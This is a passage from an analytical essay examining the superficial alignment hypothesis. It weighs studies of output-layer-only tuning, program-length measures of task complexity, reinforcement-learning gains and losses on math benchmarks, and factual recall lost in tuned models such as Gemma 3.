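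Their experiment on new knowledge has a similar gap. They fine-tuned two models on 100 news events from after the stated cutoff of the pretraining data. One was a base model, and the other had first been trained on questions that take several steps to answer. The second model then answered 81 of 100 direct questions about the events correctly and the base model answered 65, so Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that training in reasoning helps a model learn new facts. But before seeing any of the events, the second model had already answered 32 of the questions and the base model 8, so the second model gained 49 answers and the base model gained 57. The head start suggests that some answers were guessable or already in the pretraining data, and that the reasoning training helped the model produce them.

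Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is style. In a language model, the main network turns the text so far into a list of numbers h, and a final output layer W turns those into a score for each possible next token:

scores = W × h.

Chen and colleagues left the network of a LLaMA 2 base model unchanged and trained only W to match the next-token probabilities of the finished chat model. This can change which words the model favors but not how it processes the text. The table compares the adjusted model with the URIAL prompt and with fine-tuning on the LIMA examples. The TruthfulQA figures are the percentages of answers that were both true and informative.

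| Version | GSM8K, 7B | GSM8K, 13B | TruthfulQA, 7B | TruthfulQA, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7 | 6.6 | 34 | 23 |
| Base model with URIAL prompt | 4.9 | 17.7 | 41 | 50 |
| Base model tuned on LIMA examples | 5.8 | 11.4 | 42 | 51 |
| Base model with adjusted output layer | 14.0 | 22.6 | 66 | 55 |
| Chat model | 23.0 | 32.4 | 68 | 71 |

On average, the new output layer reproduced 58 percent of the chat models' gain in mathematics and 78 percent of the gain on TruthfulQA. It also stopped both models from giving unsafe or toxic answers in the tests. The part it could not reproduce seems to be calculation. When asked for the price of several boxes of pastries, the adjusted model laid out the same steps as the chat model, with the right subtotals, but then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694.

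Post-training may not have created that remainder. The base model's inner layers may be able to add correctly but need more than a new output layer to do it reliably. The experiment separates changes in word choice from deeper changes, but a deeper change could still bring out an existing ability.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar limit to what style can do in a reinforcement-trained model that began every answer with the word "Alright". Forcing the base model to begin the same way raised its score on AIME problems from 10.0 to 13.2 percent, about a third of the gain from training. The trained model also often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but inserting that word at points chosen by a fixed rule cut the score to 4.5 percent, because it helps only where there is something to check.

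### The hypothesis as a program length

These disputes persist partly because nobody had defined "capability" or "superficial" precisely. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace both words with a length. The complexity of a task T at a target score δ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reaches that score:

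C(T, δ) = the shortest length of P such that score(P) ≥ δ.

C(T, δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program that may also use a model's weights θ. The hypothesis is then that many useful tasks need a very long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it. For example, a program that solves word problems from scratch would have to encode English and arithmetic, while one that can use a language model may need only a few worked examples.

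Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues search for short programs and report the best ones they find. Each is a Python script plus whatever it adds to the model, such as a prompt, a set of training examples or a small set of extra weights. They compress the text with the model itself, so text the model predicts well takes few bits. The results are upper bounds, because a shorter program might exist.

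Some of the programs are tiny. Without adaptation, the pretrained models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2 percent. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4 percent, and much larger programs barely improved on that.

This answers some of the earlier criticism. Each target score has its own program length, so gains that continue with more data no longer count against the hypothesis as a whole. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tested Chen and colleagues' method of adjusting only the output layer. Its programs were long and scored poorly compared with the best alternatives, so a capability that the output layer can't learn may still take few bits to add elsewhere in the model.

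They then compared models before and after post-training. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed a program of about 5 million bits, or 0.6 megabytes, to reach its best GSM8K score of 67.6 percent. The post-trained version barely improved with programs longer than about 10,000 bits. The pretrained 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 kept improving until programs reached about 6 gigabytes. In their account, pretraining makes strong performance possible, and post-training greatly shortens the program needed to reach it.

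Two details weaken this as support for the claim that post-training adds nothing. Post-training raised SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K from 58.4 to 82.8 percent, and none of the programs the researchers tried brought the pretrained model to that score. Developers had also included GSM8K's training problems in the post-training data of both models, so some of the improvement may come from practice on similar questions. The researchers ran two further tasks to check for this.

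The definition also counts only the finished program, not the work of finding it. Post-training for the Olmo 3 family used about 45 billion tokens, so a short program doesn't mean that it took little training to find.

### What the lost problems contradict

If having an ability means solving a problem within a stated number of attempts, the crossovers at large k contradict the claim that post-training removes nothing. The best-supported losses, in DeepScaleR and ProRL, are small.

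The same counts support the claim that reinforcement learning adds little, since both models gained only about a third as many problems as they lost. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a later paper with the same main title as Karan and Du's, describes a growing body of evidence that reinforcement learning concentrates a model's output on reasoning that was already likely before training. There are exceptions, such as the gains in writing formal specifications, but most come from specialized tasks.

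Supervised fine-tuning fits the claim less well because it can introduce solutions from outside the model, and Wu and colleagues' SFT model gained the ability to answer more questions than it lost. The hypothesis therefore holds up better for reinforcement learning on mathematics than for the kind of training Zhou and colleagues used, although their 1,000 examples were too few to teach much.

A defender of the hypothesis could object that DeepScaleR and ProRL are the wrong test, because the hypothesis concerns the step from a base model to an assistant and neither model was a base model when its reinforcement learning began. This is a fair point about scope, and Chen Yang's retest gave only weak support for crossovers in models trained directly from base models.

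### Does choosing a subdistribution have to lose anything?

The defender's better reply is that the hypothesis predicts these losses. If alignment teaches a model to use part of its range of outputs, the model will produce less of the rest. This explains the loss of output diversity well. A base model asked for a story may write a story, a review of one or a list of writing exercises, and a good assistant should write only the story.

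It works less well for problems, because choosing a format should not change which answer is right. Suppose training confines the model to a set S of formats and changes nothing else. Every answer in S then has the probability

p_new(answer) = p(answer) / p(S),

and every answer outside S has a probability of zero. The new success rate on a problem is simply the old success rate among answers in S. If the base model solved a problem 10 percent of the time in every format, it will still solve it 10 percent of the time. The problem disappears only if all the correct solutions came in the formats that training discarded.

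Some losses fit the description of a lost format, such as the abandoned opening steps in the Countdown puzzle. The competition problems mostly don't. Ignoring the overlap in the cube problem is a mistake in geometry, not in format. A short correct opening should have restored a lost format, but it was not enough to solve ProRL's most persistent problems.

The reply can still cover these cases if "formats" includes methods and final answers. But then alignment would be teaching the model which answers to give, and the hypothesis would no longer be that alignment is largely about style. The results of MaxRL also suggest that the loss isn't inevitable.

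For facts, the reply works where the loss was a matter of form, as it mostly was for the model fine-tuned on medical exams. It is harder to explain this way why the tuned version of Gemma-3-27B recalled the areas of 30 fewer places out of 100 than the base version, because both received the same unfinished sentence. Gemma 2 lost far less on the same test, so training a model to be an assistant doesn't have to cause a loss this large.

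Even if Gemma 3 has truly lost those areas, the original hypothesis survives, because it concerns where knowledge comes from, not whether it lasts. The program-length version also survives, because it describes what a pretrained model makes easy. Program length could still help measure the loss, but the 30 missing areas would make a poor test, since a short program could list them. Giving an area to within 5 percent takes about 7 bits, even across a millionfold range of sizes, and naming the place takes perhaps a few dozen more. The whole list would need roughly a thousand bits, about a quarter of the length of the program that raised Olmo 3 to 72.2 percent on GSM8K.

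With thousands of missing areas, the two explanations would imply different program lengths. If post-training had erased the areas, the program would have to supply each one, so its length would grow in proportion to their number. If the model still held them, one short prompt or a small set of training examples might bring back most of them at once.
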